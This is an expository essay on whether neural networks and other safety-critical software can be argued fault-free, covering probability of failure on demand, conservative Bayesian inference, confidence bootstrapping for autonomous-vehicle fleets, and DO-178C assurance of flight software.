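# Can neural networks be shown to be free of serious faults? Probabilistic reliability claims for machine-learning systems

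## Faults, failures and the probability that software has none

Safety-critical software is software whose misbehaviour can kill people or do comparable harm, such as the programs that move an airliner's control surfaces or shut down a nuclear reactor. Before such a program enters service, someone has to argue that it will fail rarely enough. Engineers call making this argument assurance. For the most demanding uses, the argument cannot rest on testing, because the required failure rates are too low to observe. It depends largely on people examining the requirements, design, code and test results until they are confident that the program contains no serious fault. Developers now want to use neural networks, which get their behaviour from training on data, in similar roles. Whether anyone can have the same kind of confidence in a network is an open question, and stating it precisely requires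 a little probability theory and a few strictly defined terms.

### The vocabulary

A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system only monitors temperatures, pressures and flow rates for most of its life. When the readings show the reactor drifting into an unsafe state, the system must trip the reactor, meaning stop it safely. Each such occasion is a *demand*. For other systems, the natural unit might be a flight, a car journey or a query.

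A *failure* is an event, such as a protection system not tripping a reactor when it needed to. A *fault* is the defect that causes the failure. Suppose a programmer entered the pressure limit for one coolant loop in the wrong units. That fault is in the code from the first day, but it causes no failure until a demand arrives in which that loop's pressure is the only warning sign. In the standard vocabulary, set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the fault is dormant until then and active afterwards. The paper's definition of failure also covers a system that meets its written specification when the specification is wrong.

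Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, reserve "fault" for defects that would make the software violate its safety requirements in the application being considered. A misspelt label on an operator's screen is not a fault in this sense. A subcontractor might prefer to define faults against the specification in its contract, even if that specification is wrong, and "fault-free" would then have a different meaning.

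The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that a program fails on a demand drawn at random from a distribution that engineers call the *operational profile*. The same shutdown program has a higher pfd at a plant where the coolant loop it handles badly often gives trouble than at a plant where that loop never does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the general point in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program has a reliability only relative to an environment.

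A fixed program can have a probability of failing because the sequence of situations it encounters is random. The software itself does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, grant that in one sense it is simply correct or incorrect. If each demand independently has probability $p$ of causing a failure, the system handles $n$ demands without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. For systems that act continuously, such as flight controls, engineers usually quote a failure rate per hour.

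### What testing alone can show

The best-known target is a rate of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per flight hour. It comes from a qualitative requirement that no such failure should be expected in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put that life at $10^8$ to $10^9$ flights of about 90 minutes, which gives roughly this rate. The target is less extreme than it looks because, by a calculation that Littlewood and Strigini quote, a system that just meets it has about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft carries many such systems.

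Now suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours under realistic conditions without failing. How long will it go on? Littlewood and Strigini assume a constant but unknown failure rate $\lambda$, so that the chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To represent an observer with no other information, they treat all values of $\lambda$ as equally plausible beforehand. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then gives $\lambda$ the density $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and averaging over it yields

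$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours})=\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t=t_0$ gives one half, so after $t_0$ hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another $t_0$ hours. Reaching an even chance of surviving $10^9$ hours therefore requires first observing $10^9$ failure-free hours, or about 115,000 years.

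Littlewood and Strigini agree that their completely ignorant observer is unrealistic, and they work out what a better-informed observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after $10^3$ hours without failure, that the median time to failure is $10^6$ hours. In the mildest case they examine, the observer must already give the program a 46 per cent chance of lasting $10^6$ hours. The test raises that chance only to 50 per cent, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior belief, which needs its own justification.

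Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by conventional statistics. They calculate how long it would take, on average, to see one failure in a system whose failure probability is $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission. With ten copies on test, it would take $10^9$ hours, or about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years, and they note that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten.

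Fixing bugs as they turn up does not make the method work either. Faults that cause frequent errors are found first, so each successive fault is rarer and takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli extrapolated failure data from an experimental program to the $10^{-9}$ requirement and estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

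Systems that rarely have to act are an exception, and the reactor example comes close to being one, because a test bench can run through a lifetime of their demands quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate, a system that receives ten inputs per second needs over a million years of testing to meet their target, while one that receives a single input per month needs 16 days. Computers have since become far faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible. They think the doubt is now whether the simulator presents the demands the plant would present, and whether the oracle, the procedure that marks each response right or wrong, is itself right. They also disown the fixed limits of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ that other writers had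 attributed to them, since what testing can establish depends on the system and on the evidence one can gather about it. For a flight-control program that handles ten or more inputs per second, though, the gap is still several orders of magnitude.

### Confidence that there is no fault

The even-odds result applies to someone who knows only that the program has run without failing. Assessors have also examined how the program works, but this knowledge is hard to turn into a failure rate. Reviews, proofs and traceability checks look for faults in the software as written, while a failure rate measures how often it fails in use. No accepted calculation leads from "experts reviewed this thoroughly" to "this fails less than once in $10^9$ hours". In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) set out a theory of how certification works that avoids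 this calculation: scrutiny supports a belief that the software has no faults of the relevant kind, and software with no such faults cannot fail in the relevant way.

The strength of that belief is $p_{nf}$, the probability that the software is non-faulty. Unlike a pfd, $p_{nf}$ describes the state of the assessor's knowledge, because the shutdown program either contains the units mistake or does not, whatever demands happen to arise. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) use the complementary probability of imperfection, which they treat as an assessor's degree of belief that the system would fail on at least one possible demand. Rushby and colleagues give the number some empirical content by suggesting that certifiers imagine 100 systems that have passed the same scrutiny and say how many would ever fail because of the kind of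 flaw it was meant to exclude. An answer of five corresponds to a $p_{nf}$ of 0.95.

Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that practitioners they respected firmly opposed assigning probabilities to design faults, which they saw as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini replied that any dispute over which practices give better assurance is already a dispute about how likely failures are, so it is better to have it openly. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve the worry about self-delusion, because the mathematics still allows an assessor to write down 0.99 on thin evidence.

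Given a value for $p_{nf}$, the rest is short. Let $q$ be the pfd the system has if it is faulty. A randomly chosen demand can lead to failure in two ways, and their probabilities add:

$$\text{pfd}=P(\text{fails}\mid\text{fault-free})\,p_{nf}+P(\text{fails}\mid\text{faulty})\,(1-p_{nf}).$$

The first term is zero, because fault-free software does not fail. This leaves

$$\text{pfd}=(1-p_{nf})\,q.$$

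For a run of $n$ independent demands, the fault-free system survives with certainty and the faulty one with probability $(1-q)^n$, so

$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ demands})=p_{nf}+(1-p_{nf})(1-q)^n.$$

As $n$ grows, the second term approaches zero while the first stays constant. The system's chance of never having failed therefore remains at or above $p_{nf}$, however long it runs.

This floor is easy to lose by a wrong shortcut, which is to compute the pfd first and then raise $(1-\text{pfd})$ to the power $n$. Suppose scrutiny of the shutdown program justifies $p_{nf}=0.9$, and suppose that a faulty version would fail on one demand in a thousand, so $q=10^{-3}$. The pfd is then $0.1\times10^{-3}=10^{-4}$. Compare a second system that certainly has faults and fails on one demand in ten thousand. On any single demand the two are equally risky. Over many demands, counted across every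 plant that uses the design, their chances of surviving without a failure come apart:

| Demands | Possibly fault-free system ($p_{nf}=0.9$, $q=10^{-3}$) | Certainly faulty system (pfd $=10^{-4}$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.937 | 0.905 |
| 10,000 | 0.900 | 0.368 |
| 100,000 | 0.900 | 0.00005 |

A system that certainly has faults could fail on each new demand. For the system that may be fault-free, most of the uncertainty is about which program the developers delivered, and that was settled before the first demand. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that, without any claim of fault-freeness, one would have to show a pfd of about $10^{-5}$ to be 90 per cent sure of 10,000 demands without a failure.

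The second advantage they give is that a fault-free program remains fault-free when the mix of demands changes, provided that the range of demands and the required responses stay the same, whereas a measured pfd holds only for the operational profile used to measure it. A fault-free shutdown program would therefore still have no faults if it were moved to the plant with the troublesome coolant loop.

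The floor is less reassuring early in a system's life. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine avionics software with a 90 per cent chance of having no catastrophic fault and a 1 per cent chance of failure per flight if it has one. On paper, they say, the 90 per cent could satisfy the rule that no catastrophic failure be expected in the life of the type. But by the survival formula, the chance of losing an aircraft within the first hundred flights is about 6 per cent, which no regulator would accept. So an assessor also needs some evidence that $q$ is small. Failure-free operation can provide that evidence and also raise confidence that the software is fault-free. Researchers now apply the Bayesian calculation for this to driverless-car software, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes.

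A claim that software is reliable can survive an occasional failure, but for Littlewood and Rushby a single relevant failure in testing refutes a claim that it is perfect, and the component must be replaced. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the worst-case reliability prediction for a very long future settles at the probability that the software has no faults if no failures have occurred, and goes to zero if any have.

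### Written code and trained networks

A high $p_{nf}$ is easier to believe for a simple system. Littlewood and Rushby recall that the main protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, had about 100,000 lines, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was correct. The much simpler hard-wired backup might have supported such a claim. A neural network's code is short and generic: it multiplies the inputs by a set of numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function, passes the output to the next layer and repeats. The complexity is in the weights, which determine what the network does and may number from thousands to many billions. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. It repeatedly runs the network on a large set of examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the discrepancy.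 One could train a network on records of real and simulated emergencies to decide when to trip the reactor. Once training stopped and the weights were fixed, the network would be an ordinary mathematical function with a pfd under any given operational profile, and the formulas above would hold for it unchanged.

The hand-written shutdown program has a line that compares a loop's pressure with a limit, a design document that explains the limit, and a safety requirement that the design is meant to satisfy, so an engineer searching for the units mistake knows where to look. The trained version has no such line, and no one chose the value of any particular weight for a reason. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the gap as the absence of any low-level design that one could trace from requirements to code, and quotes a report on neural networks in aviation according to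 which the link between the two is "statistical rather than deterministic". Bloomfield and Rushby judge that the understanding needed to rule out faults is currently infeasible for machine learning, and they prefer to place simpler, checkable components around it. Their judgement concerns present methods, and it leaves the survival formula without a value for $p_{nf}$. It remains to be asked whether any scrutiny of the training, the weights and the resulting behaviour can justify a high one.

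## How confidence in fault-freeness and failure-free operation combine

Suppose an assessor has settled on a value of $p_{nf}$ for the reactor's shutdown program. The survival formula also needs $q$, the pfd the program has if it is faulty, and the assessor has little basis for choosing one. Expensive verification does not guarantee that $q$ is small. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. The assessor may instead have a record of operation without failures. Strigini and Povyakalo worked out how much such a record adds to $p_{nf}$ while assuming nothing about $q$.

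### A prior with most of it left blank

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what the assessor believes about the pfd before seeing the record. In this model, the prior assigns probability $p_{nf}$ to a pfd of exactly zero and spreads the remaining $1-p_{nf}$ over pfds above zero, according to an unspecified density $f(q)$.

Now the program handles $T_{past}$ demands without failing. A program with pfd $q$ had a probability of $(1-q)^{T_{past}}$ of producing that record, so Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each $q$ by this factor. The lump at zero keeps its full weight, because a fault-free program was certain to produce a clean record. The probability that the next $T_{fut}$ demands will also pass without failure is then

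$$R=\frac{p_{nf}+(1-p_{nf})\int_0^1(1-q)^{T_{past}+T_{fut}}f(q)\,dq}{p_{nf}+(1-p_{nf})\int_0^1(1-q)^{T_{past}}f(q)\,dq}.$$

Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that an expert's estimate of $f(q)$ would be of much use. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn how each turned out, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but a software assessor deals with comparatively few products and hardly ever learns their true pfds. Choosing a mathematically convenient curve is no better. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a full curve adds beliefs the assessor never held, and that the conclusion depends heavily on those added beliefs when the data contain few or no failures.

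Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids the problem by letting the assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, without specifying a full prior distribution. The assessor then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

This conservative approach can require more or less evidence than a conventional statistical calculation. Zhao and colleagues considered how many fatality-free miles would give 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe as the average American driver. The conventional calculation gives 275 million. Under CBI, an assessor who was 10 per cent sure beforehand that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver would need 476 million, while one who was 90 per cent sure would need only 69 million.

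### Finding the worst case

Let $k=T_{fut}/T_{past}$, so $k=5$ means predicting five times as far ahead as the record goes back. Finding the worst $f(q)$ takes two steps.

The first step shows that the worst density puts all its weight on a single pfd. For a program with pfd $q$, write $y=(1-q)^{T_{past}}$ for the chance that it would have produced the clean record, and let $x$ be the average of $y$ over all the pfds a faulty program might have. The denominator of $R$ depends only on $x$. The numerator contains the average of $y^{1+k}$, and because $y^{1+k}$ curves upwards, this average is never less than $x^{1+k}$ and equals it only when $y$ does not vary. So for any spread-out density there is a single pfd that gives the same denominator and a smaller numerator. Strigini and Povyakalo prove this with Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of powers. A clean record makes the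 lower pfds more probable, which raises the chance of future failure-free operation, but it cannot do this when every faulty program has the same pfd.

The second step is to find which single pfd is worst. The problem has shrunk to choosing one number $x$ between 0 and 1 to minimise

$$R(x)=\frac{p_{nf}+(1-p_{nf})\,x^{1+k}}{p_{nf}+(1-p_{nf})\,x}.$$

Both extremes are harmless. If a faulty program would fail on almost every demand, then one that has survived for a while is almost certainly not faulty. If a faulty program would almost never fail, it hardly matters that it is faulty. The danger lies in between, with a fault mild enough to have stayed hidden so far and serious enough to show itself soon. The table works this out for $p_{nf}=0.9$, a record of 1,000 clean demands and a prediction for the next 5,000:

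| pfd if faulty | Chance that a faulty program passes the first 1,000 | Chance that it then passes the next 5,000 | Overall chance of no failure in the next 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.995 |
| 0.0001 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.964 |
| 0.00037 | 0.691 | 0.157 | 0.940 |
| 0.001 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.961 |
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.000 | 0.99999 |

Setting the derivative of $R(x)$ to zero gives the exact minimum, at which

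$$R_{min}=(1+k)\,x^k.$$

The general theorem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, which contains the 2013 model as a special case, leads to the same condition. For $p_{nf}=0.9$ and $k=5$, the worst $x$ is about 0.69 and $R_{min}$ is about 0.94. At that value of $x$, a faulty program had a 69 per cent chance of producing the clean record, so the record raises the probability of fault-freeness from 0.9 to $0.9/(0.9+0.1\times0.69)$, or about 0.929. If the program is faulty, it runs without failure for a further period five times as long with probability $0.69^5$, or about 0.157. The overall probability of failure-free operation over that period is therefore $0.929+0.071\times0.157\approx0.94$.

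The length of the record enters only through the ratio $k$, so the 0.94 applies equally to 5,000 demands after 1,000 and to 5 million after 1 million. When the assessor looks ahead exactly as far as the record goes back, so that $k=1$, the minimum simplifies to

$$R_{min}=\frac{2\sqrt{p_{nf}}}{1+\sqrt{p_{nf}}}.$$

A $p_{nf}$ of 0.9 then gives 0.97, and a $p_{nf}$ of 0.5 gives 0.83. The completely ignorant observer in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation got even odds, the same result a conservative assessor gets with a $p_{nf}$ of one in nine.

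The worst-case chance of failure-free operation can be very high for systems that seldom have to act. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine a protection system that has passed 1,000 realistic tests and will face 100 demands in its lifetime. With a $p_{nf}$ of 0.9, the worst-case chance that it never fails in service is above 99 per cent.

The 0.929 in the worked example is not safe to quote by itself, because it comes from the prior that is worst for predicting the next 5,000 demands. The worst prior for estimating the probability that the program is fault-free is a different one, in which a faulty program has a pfd so small that it would have produced the same clean record. Under that prior, the probability stays at 0.9 despite the clean record. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question produces errors on the optimistic side. In the worst case, clean operation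 therefore never raises $p_{nf}$ itself. It raises confidence only about a finite stretch of future operation, and $R_{min}$ falls back towards $p_{nf}$ as that stretch lengthens.

### Why a flat prior is not cautious

An assessor who doesn't know the pfd of a faulty program might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This looks impartial, and even gloomy, since it implies that a faulty program fails on half of all demands on average. But the integral of $(1-q)^n$ from 0 to 1 is $1/(n+1)$, so the prediction becomes

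$$R_{flat}=\frac{p_{nf}+(1-p_{nf})/(T_{past}+T_{fut}+1)}{p_{nf}+(1-p_{nf})/(T_{past}+1)}.$$

With $p_{nf}=0.9$ and 1,000 failure-free demands so far, the predicted chance of a failure in the next 5,000 is about 1 in 10,800. The worst-case calculation gives 6 per cent, roughly 650 times as much.

The flat prior is misleading because it assumes that most faulty programs fail often. Under this prior, only one faulty program in a thousand would have a pfd below 0.001, so almost any faulty program would fail during the first 1,000 demands. If no failure appears, the calculated probability that the program is fault-free is therefore close to 1. This confidence comes from the assumption that faults would cause failures quickly, for which the assessor had no evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo advise using a specific prior if there are strong reasons for it, and also calculating the worst case to see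 how much the prediction depends on that prior.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* shows how much the required testing depends on the assumed prior, in a case where the prior gives no probability to a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of exactly zero. Under a flat prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough to claim with 99 per cent probability that the next 46 will succeed. If the assessor keeps only the probability that the flat prior places in each of three ranges of pfd, and takes the worst case over everything else, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

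### Confidence bootstrapping

Rushby and colleagues note that flight tests before an airliner is certified might provide 1,000 failure-free flights, while the fleet may eventually make $10^8$ to $10^9$. For a prediction over the fleet's whole life, the tests therefore add practically nothing to $p_{nf}$. When the airliner enters service, however, it is enough to be confident about the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they help to justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

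Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the same idea with round numbers. If the first year of service will involve $10^5$ hours of operation, and prior assurance gives 95 per cent confidence that the system has no faults, they judge $10^4$ hours of failure-free testing to be sufficient. The formula above then gives a worst-case probability of about 96 per cent that the system completes the year without failure.

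Bishop and colleagues developed this into a method for managing fleets of autonomous vehicles, which they call confidence bootstrapping. A decision maker first fixes the confidence $C$ required that no mishap will occur. The value of $p_{nf}$ then determines the largest permissible $k$, and the amount of operation covered, $k\,T_{past}$, is the *confidence horizon*. To find the $p_{nf}$ that a given $k$ requires, one sets $R_{min}$ equal to $C$ and solves:

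$$x=\left(\frac{C}{1+k}\right)^{1/k},\qquad p_{nf}=\frac{k\,x^{1+k}}{1-C+k\,x^{1+k}}.$$

If the number of vehicles and the way they are used stay the same, operation is proportional to calendar time and the horizon can be read in years. These are some of the values that Bishop and colleagues report, with the horizon that one clean year supports:

| $k$ | Horizon after one clean year, constant fleet | $p_{nf}$ needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
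|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 years | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 years | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 5 years | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | about 10 weeks | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.04 | about 2 weeks | 0.0092 | 0.071 | 0.53 |

In the 95 per cent column, one failure-free year permits five years of operation if $p_{nf}$ is 0.92, but only about two weeks if it is 0.071. In the top row, the required $p_{nf}$ practically equals the confidence sought, so operating experience adds almost nothing to predictions far beyond the record. The method is most useful in the lower rows, where a modest $p_{nf}$ can support much higher confidence over a short period.

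A fleet of constant size with a $k$ of 5 soon needs no further permissions. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a year-long pilot, where two months without failure give enough confidence for the remaining ten. For specialised heavy vehicles in a mine, with a planned life of 30 years, five years without failure give enough confidence for the remaining 25.

At a $p_{nf}$ of 0.071 the guarantee is much weaker, and renewing the permission every two weeks can hide this. Each renewal is justified if the fleet is still free of failures, and each period is slightly longer than the last. But after one failure-free year, the $k=1$ formula guarantees only a 42 per cent probability that the second will also be failure-free. A regulator could therefore approve every renewal at 95 per cent confidence and still be more likely than not to see a failure in that second year.

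### Fleets that grow

A horizon measured in vehicle-months runs out sooner when there are more vehicles. Suppose a factory delivers vehicles at a constant rate $r$, and each starts work at once and handles $o$ demands a year. After $t$ years the fleet numbers $rt$, and its total operation so far is

$$T_{past}=\int_0^t r\,o\,\tau\,d\tau=\frac{r\,o\,t^2}{2}.$$

The horizon ends $h$ years later, when total operation has reached $(k+1)$ times this amount. By the same formula, the total will then be $r\,o\,(t+h)^2/2$. Equating the two gives $(t+h)^2=(k+1)\,t^2$, and so

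$$h=\left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t.$$

For $k=5$, one clean year now covers about a year and five months instead of five years. For $k=1$ it covers five months, and for $k=0.04$ about a week. The result does not depend on the rate of production, so a large factory and a small one have the same horizon in calendar time if each keeps a steady rate.

A change in the production rate does affect the horizon. Bishop and colleagues consider a fleet with $k=5$ that has grown steadily for five years and has a horizon of 7.2 years. Opening a second identical production line cuts the horizon to 5.8 years. Quadrupling production cuts it to 4.5 years, and it then takes about three more failure-free years to return to 7.2.

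The drop is sharpest when a pilot scheme moves to mass production. In another of their examples, five vehicles run for 24 months, and then ten new ones enter service every month. The pilot's 120 vehicle-months support a horizon of 600 vehicle-months, which would last five vehicles ten years but lasts the growing fleet only about ten months. If the operator instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15 months. The operator can therefore control the risk by choosing how fast to expand, without any new evidence about the software.

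### What the calculation assumes

The system must stay the same, because a software update strictly creates a new program, and the failure-free record belongs to the old one. Bishop and colleagues think this condition is realistic for what they call type-Z vehicles, such as self-moving factory cranes and driverless metro trains, which perform well-understood tasks in protected places. Engineers traditionally avoid altering the critical functions of such systems because alterations undermine confidence that was hard to gain. For type-A vehicles, which are self-driving cars sold to the public, Bishop and colleagues accept that the model holds only for the short periods between upgrades, unless the developer can show convincingly that an upgrade has not made the car less safe.

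The operational profile must also stay the same, so that past demands are a fair sample of future ones. For example, a record gathered in summer doesn't support a prediction about winter. This condition is hardest to meet at the beginning, when the method is most needed, because a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where the fleet will eventually run.

The formulas also treat failures on different demands as independent events. Bishop and colleagues call this a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare, but Salako and Zhao (2022) conclude in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that it can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Failures can cluster, for instance when the inputs stay for a while in a region that the software handles badly. Salako and Zhao model this with the probability that one failure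 is followed immediately by another. In the extreme case where that probability is one, the result of the first demand repeats on every later demand, so a clean test of a million demands is no more informative than a clean test of one.

Their conclusion is about claims that the pfd is below some bound, which differ from claims about a confidence horizon. In their model, clustering makes a first failure rarer in the future by the same factor as in the past, so the ratio the horizon depends on barely changes. For bootstrapping, the more serious danger seems to be that past demands resembled one another more than future ones will, which is a problem with the operational profile.

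Finally, the record must contain no failures, which assumes that someone would have noticed any that occurred. Bishop and colleagues would prefer to count every event that could have led to an accident, but they recognise that the logs may record only serious accidents reliably.

The confidence lost when an assumption proves false depends on $p_{nf}$. Suppose the program and the range of possible demands stay the same, but the mix of demands becomes so much harsher that a faulty program would fail almost at once. The record of failure-free operation then adds no confidence, but the chance of no failure is still at least $p_{nf}$. An assessor who claimed 95 per cent confidence using a $p_{nf}$ of 0.92 can still claim 92 per cent, while one who used a $p_{nf}$ of 0.071 can claim only 7.1 per cent.

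### What one failure does

A single relevant failure refutes the claim of fault-freeness, so Bayes' rule then assigns no probability to a pfd of zero. All the probability lies on the faulty part of the prior, which the assessor has not specified. If that part is concentrated at a single pfd $q$, the probability of no failures in the next $T_{fut}$ demands is $(1-q)^{T_{fut}}$, and the assessor's stated beliefs allow $q$ to be close to one. The worst-case confidence is therefore zero, however many successes came before the failure or come after it.

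That seems absurd for a program that has handled 999,999 demands out of a million. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* defends the result on the grounds that the method can be only as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs allow, and this assessor gave no reason to think that a faulty program would still be reliable. An assessor with evidence that the software is very reliable even if imperfect can state that belief too, and confidence then recovers with further failure-free operation.

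Strigini and Povyakalo anticipated the complaint that their argument is fragile, and they consider the fragility an advantage. When a product with a reputation for being practically free of design faults fails in a way that may come from its design, people normally take it out of service and correct the fault, which creates a new product with a new prior. Or they show that the design was not responsible, or that the fault is real but its pfd is acceptably low. In every case they abandon the old argument rather than adjust the estimated reliability a little and carry on. Bishop and colleagues add that if the target is less than one serious accident in $10^8$ kilometres, an accident in the first $10^5$ is a very strong sign that the vehicle does not meet it.

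This defence is convincing for a shutdown system or a mine truck, which should never have an accident of the relevant kind. It is weaker for a car that sells in millions. A car that exactly meets the target of one accident in $10^8$ kilometres has about a 10 per cent chance of an accident in its fleet's first $10^7$ kilometres, and an even chance by $7\times10^7$. Even an acceptable fleet will eventually have an accident, and the argument will then no longer hold. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for type-A vehicles only in the early period of adoption. Ordinary statistical methods can be used much later, once there are enough accidents to count, but in 2022 they had no adequate method for the years in between. They also outline a weaker starting assumption for complex systems, that the pfd is negligibly small instead of zero.

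### The risk to early users

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, rejects bootstrapping as a way to justify operation on public roads. He argues in *SCSC Talk* (2022) that it exposes road users to undue risk, whether the developer relies on accumulated miles alone or also claims that the software is "probably perfect", and that releasing updates in phases has the same problem. In the slides for the talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that testing without a driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping will not fix it. He proposes bootstrapping on the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe, instead of on vehicle testing.

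Bloomfield and Rushby read him as opposing bootstrapping that rests only on tests and growing experience, but accepting it as sound when justified prior confidence supports it. The talk mentions "probably perfect" arguments, which suggests a broader objection. The two positions are compatible if he accepts the mathematics but objects to imposing the risk.

The model supports his point about the size of the early risk. With a $p_{nf}$ of 0.9, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is about 0.04 divided by the number of failure-free demands so far. The next passenger faces a risk of up to 1 in 25,000 after 1,000 failure-free trips, and up to 1 in 25 million after a million. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early adopters bear more risk than later ones, but argue that this is ethically sound because the estimated risk in every period is low enough to provide adequate assurance.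 They compare it with the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an operator shows that the initial risk is tolerable and then uses successful experience to reduce the estimate further.

The reply is a good one if the initial $p_{nf}$ is justified. If it is too high, the risk in the early periods is not tolerable, and it falls on everyone on the road, including pedestrians and other drivers who did not choose to adopt the system. The calculation would not reveal the error, because it takes $p_{nf}$ as given, and the first months without failures would look much the same whether the true figure was 0.9 or 0.5.

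## The record of heavily scrutinised conventional software

Any check on the value of $p_{nf}$ has to come from outside the bootstrapping calculation. For conventional software, the obvious source is the record of programs that passed the exhaustive examination developers undertake to justify a high $p_{nf}$. Many of the best-known examples are flight software.

### What the scrutiny consists of

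Developers of airliner software work to a guidance document called DO-178C. It assigns each program a level according to the worst that a failure could do, and sets a number of objectives for each level. In the slides for their 2014 proposal, Rushby and colleagues match the levels to failure rates:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Associated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | $10^{-9}$ |
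| B | Hazardous | 69 | $10^{-7}$ |
| C | Major | 62 | $10^{-5}$ |
| D | Minor | 26 | $10^{-3}$ |

The required failure rate falls a hundredfold from level B to level A, but the developer has only two more objectives to meet. One is a stricter standard of test coverage. If the reactor program trips when the pressure is high and the sensor is healthy, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The other is a check on any machine code that the compiler added and that nobody can trace to the source code. Level A also requires someone other than the author to do more of the checks. Rushby and colleagues suggest that the extra objectives make an assessor more confident of the same property, the absence of serious faults. Each level would then correspond to a value of $p_{nf}$, with the highest at level A.

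Much of the work is traceability. Engineers link every requirement to the parts of the design that meet it, then to lines of code and to tests. They also follow the links backwards to find code that does not trace to any requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the process more abstractly as three checks, taken from a proposed basis for future aircraft certification in the United States. *Intent* means that the specification captures the requirements. *Correctness* means that the implementation meets the specification. *Innocuity* means that any part of the implementation that does not come from the requirements, such as unused code in a software library, does no unacceptable harm. If a programmer typed the shutdown program's pressure limit in the wrong units, the correctness check should find the mistake, but if the wrong units were already in the specification, the intent check should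 find it.

Before the three checks, engineers have to show that the requirements would keep the plant or aircraft safe. Bloomfield and Rushby call this validation, and say its assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the job. Engineers could in principle do the three checks perfectly, because these compare one document or program with another, whereas validation compares a document with the world.

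Assessors do not expect to find faults at this stage, and Rushby and colleagues say finding any would cast serious doubt on how the software was developed. This makes the standard hard to evaluate, because one cannot count the faults it removes. The evidence has to come from what happened to the software afterwards.

### Airliners in service

While the inquiries into two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were still open, John Rushby of the research institute SRI wrote that software had caused no airliner crashes or serious incidents. His claim covers a very large number of flights, since the Airbus A320 family alone had made more than 62 million by 2014.

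A record this long is good evidence of a low failure rate, but weaker evidence that the software has no faults. A program that failed catastrophically once in 100 million flights would have a 54 per cent chance of completing 62 million flights without a catastrophic failure. Over a fleet life of a billion flights, it would fail about ten times.

Manufacturers also revised the software over the course of those flights. When an incident exposes a defect, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct the defect or work around it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which such repairs greatly improve long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying and some repairs are imperfect. Repairs made after delivery may therefore partly explain the airliner record, whereas $p_{nf}$ concerns the program as delivered.

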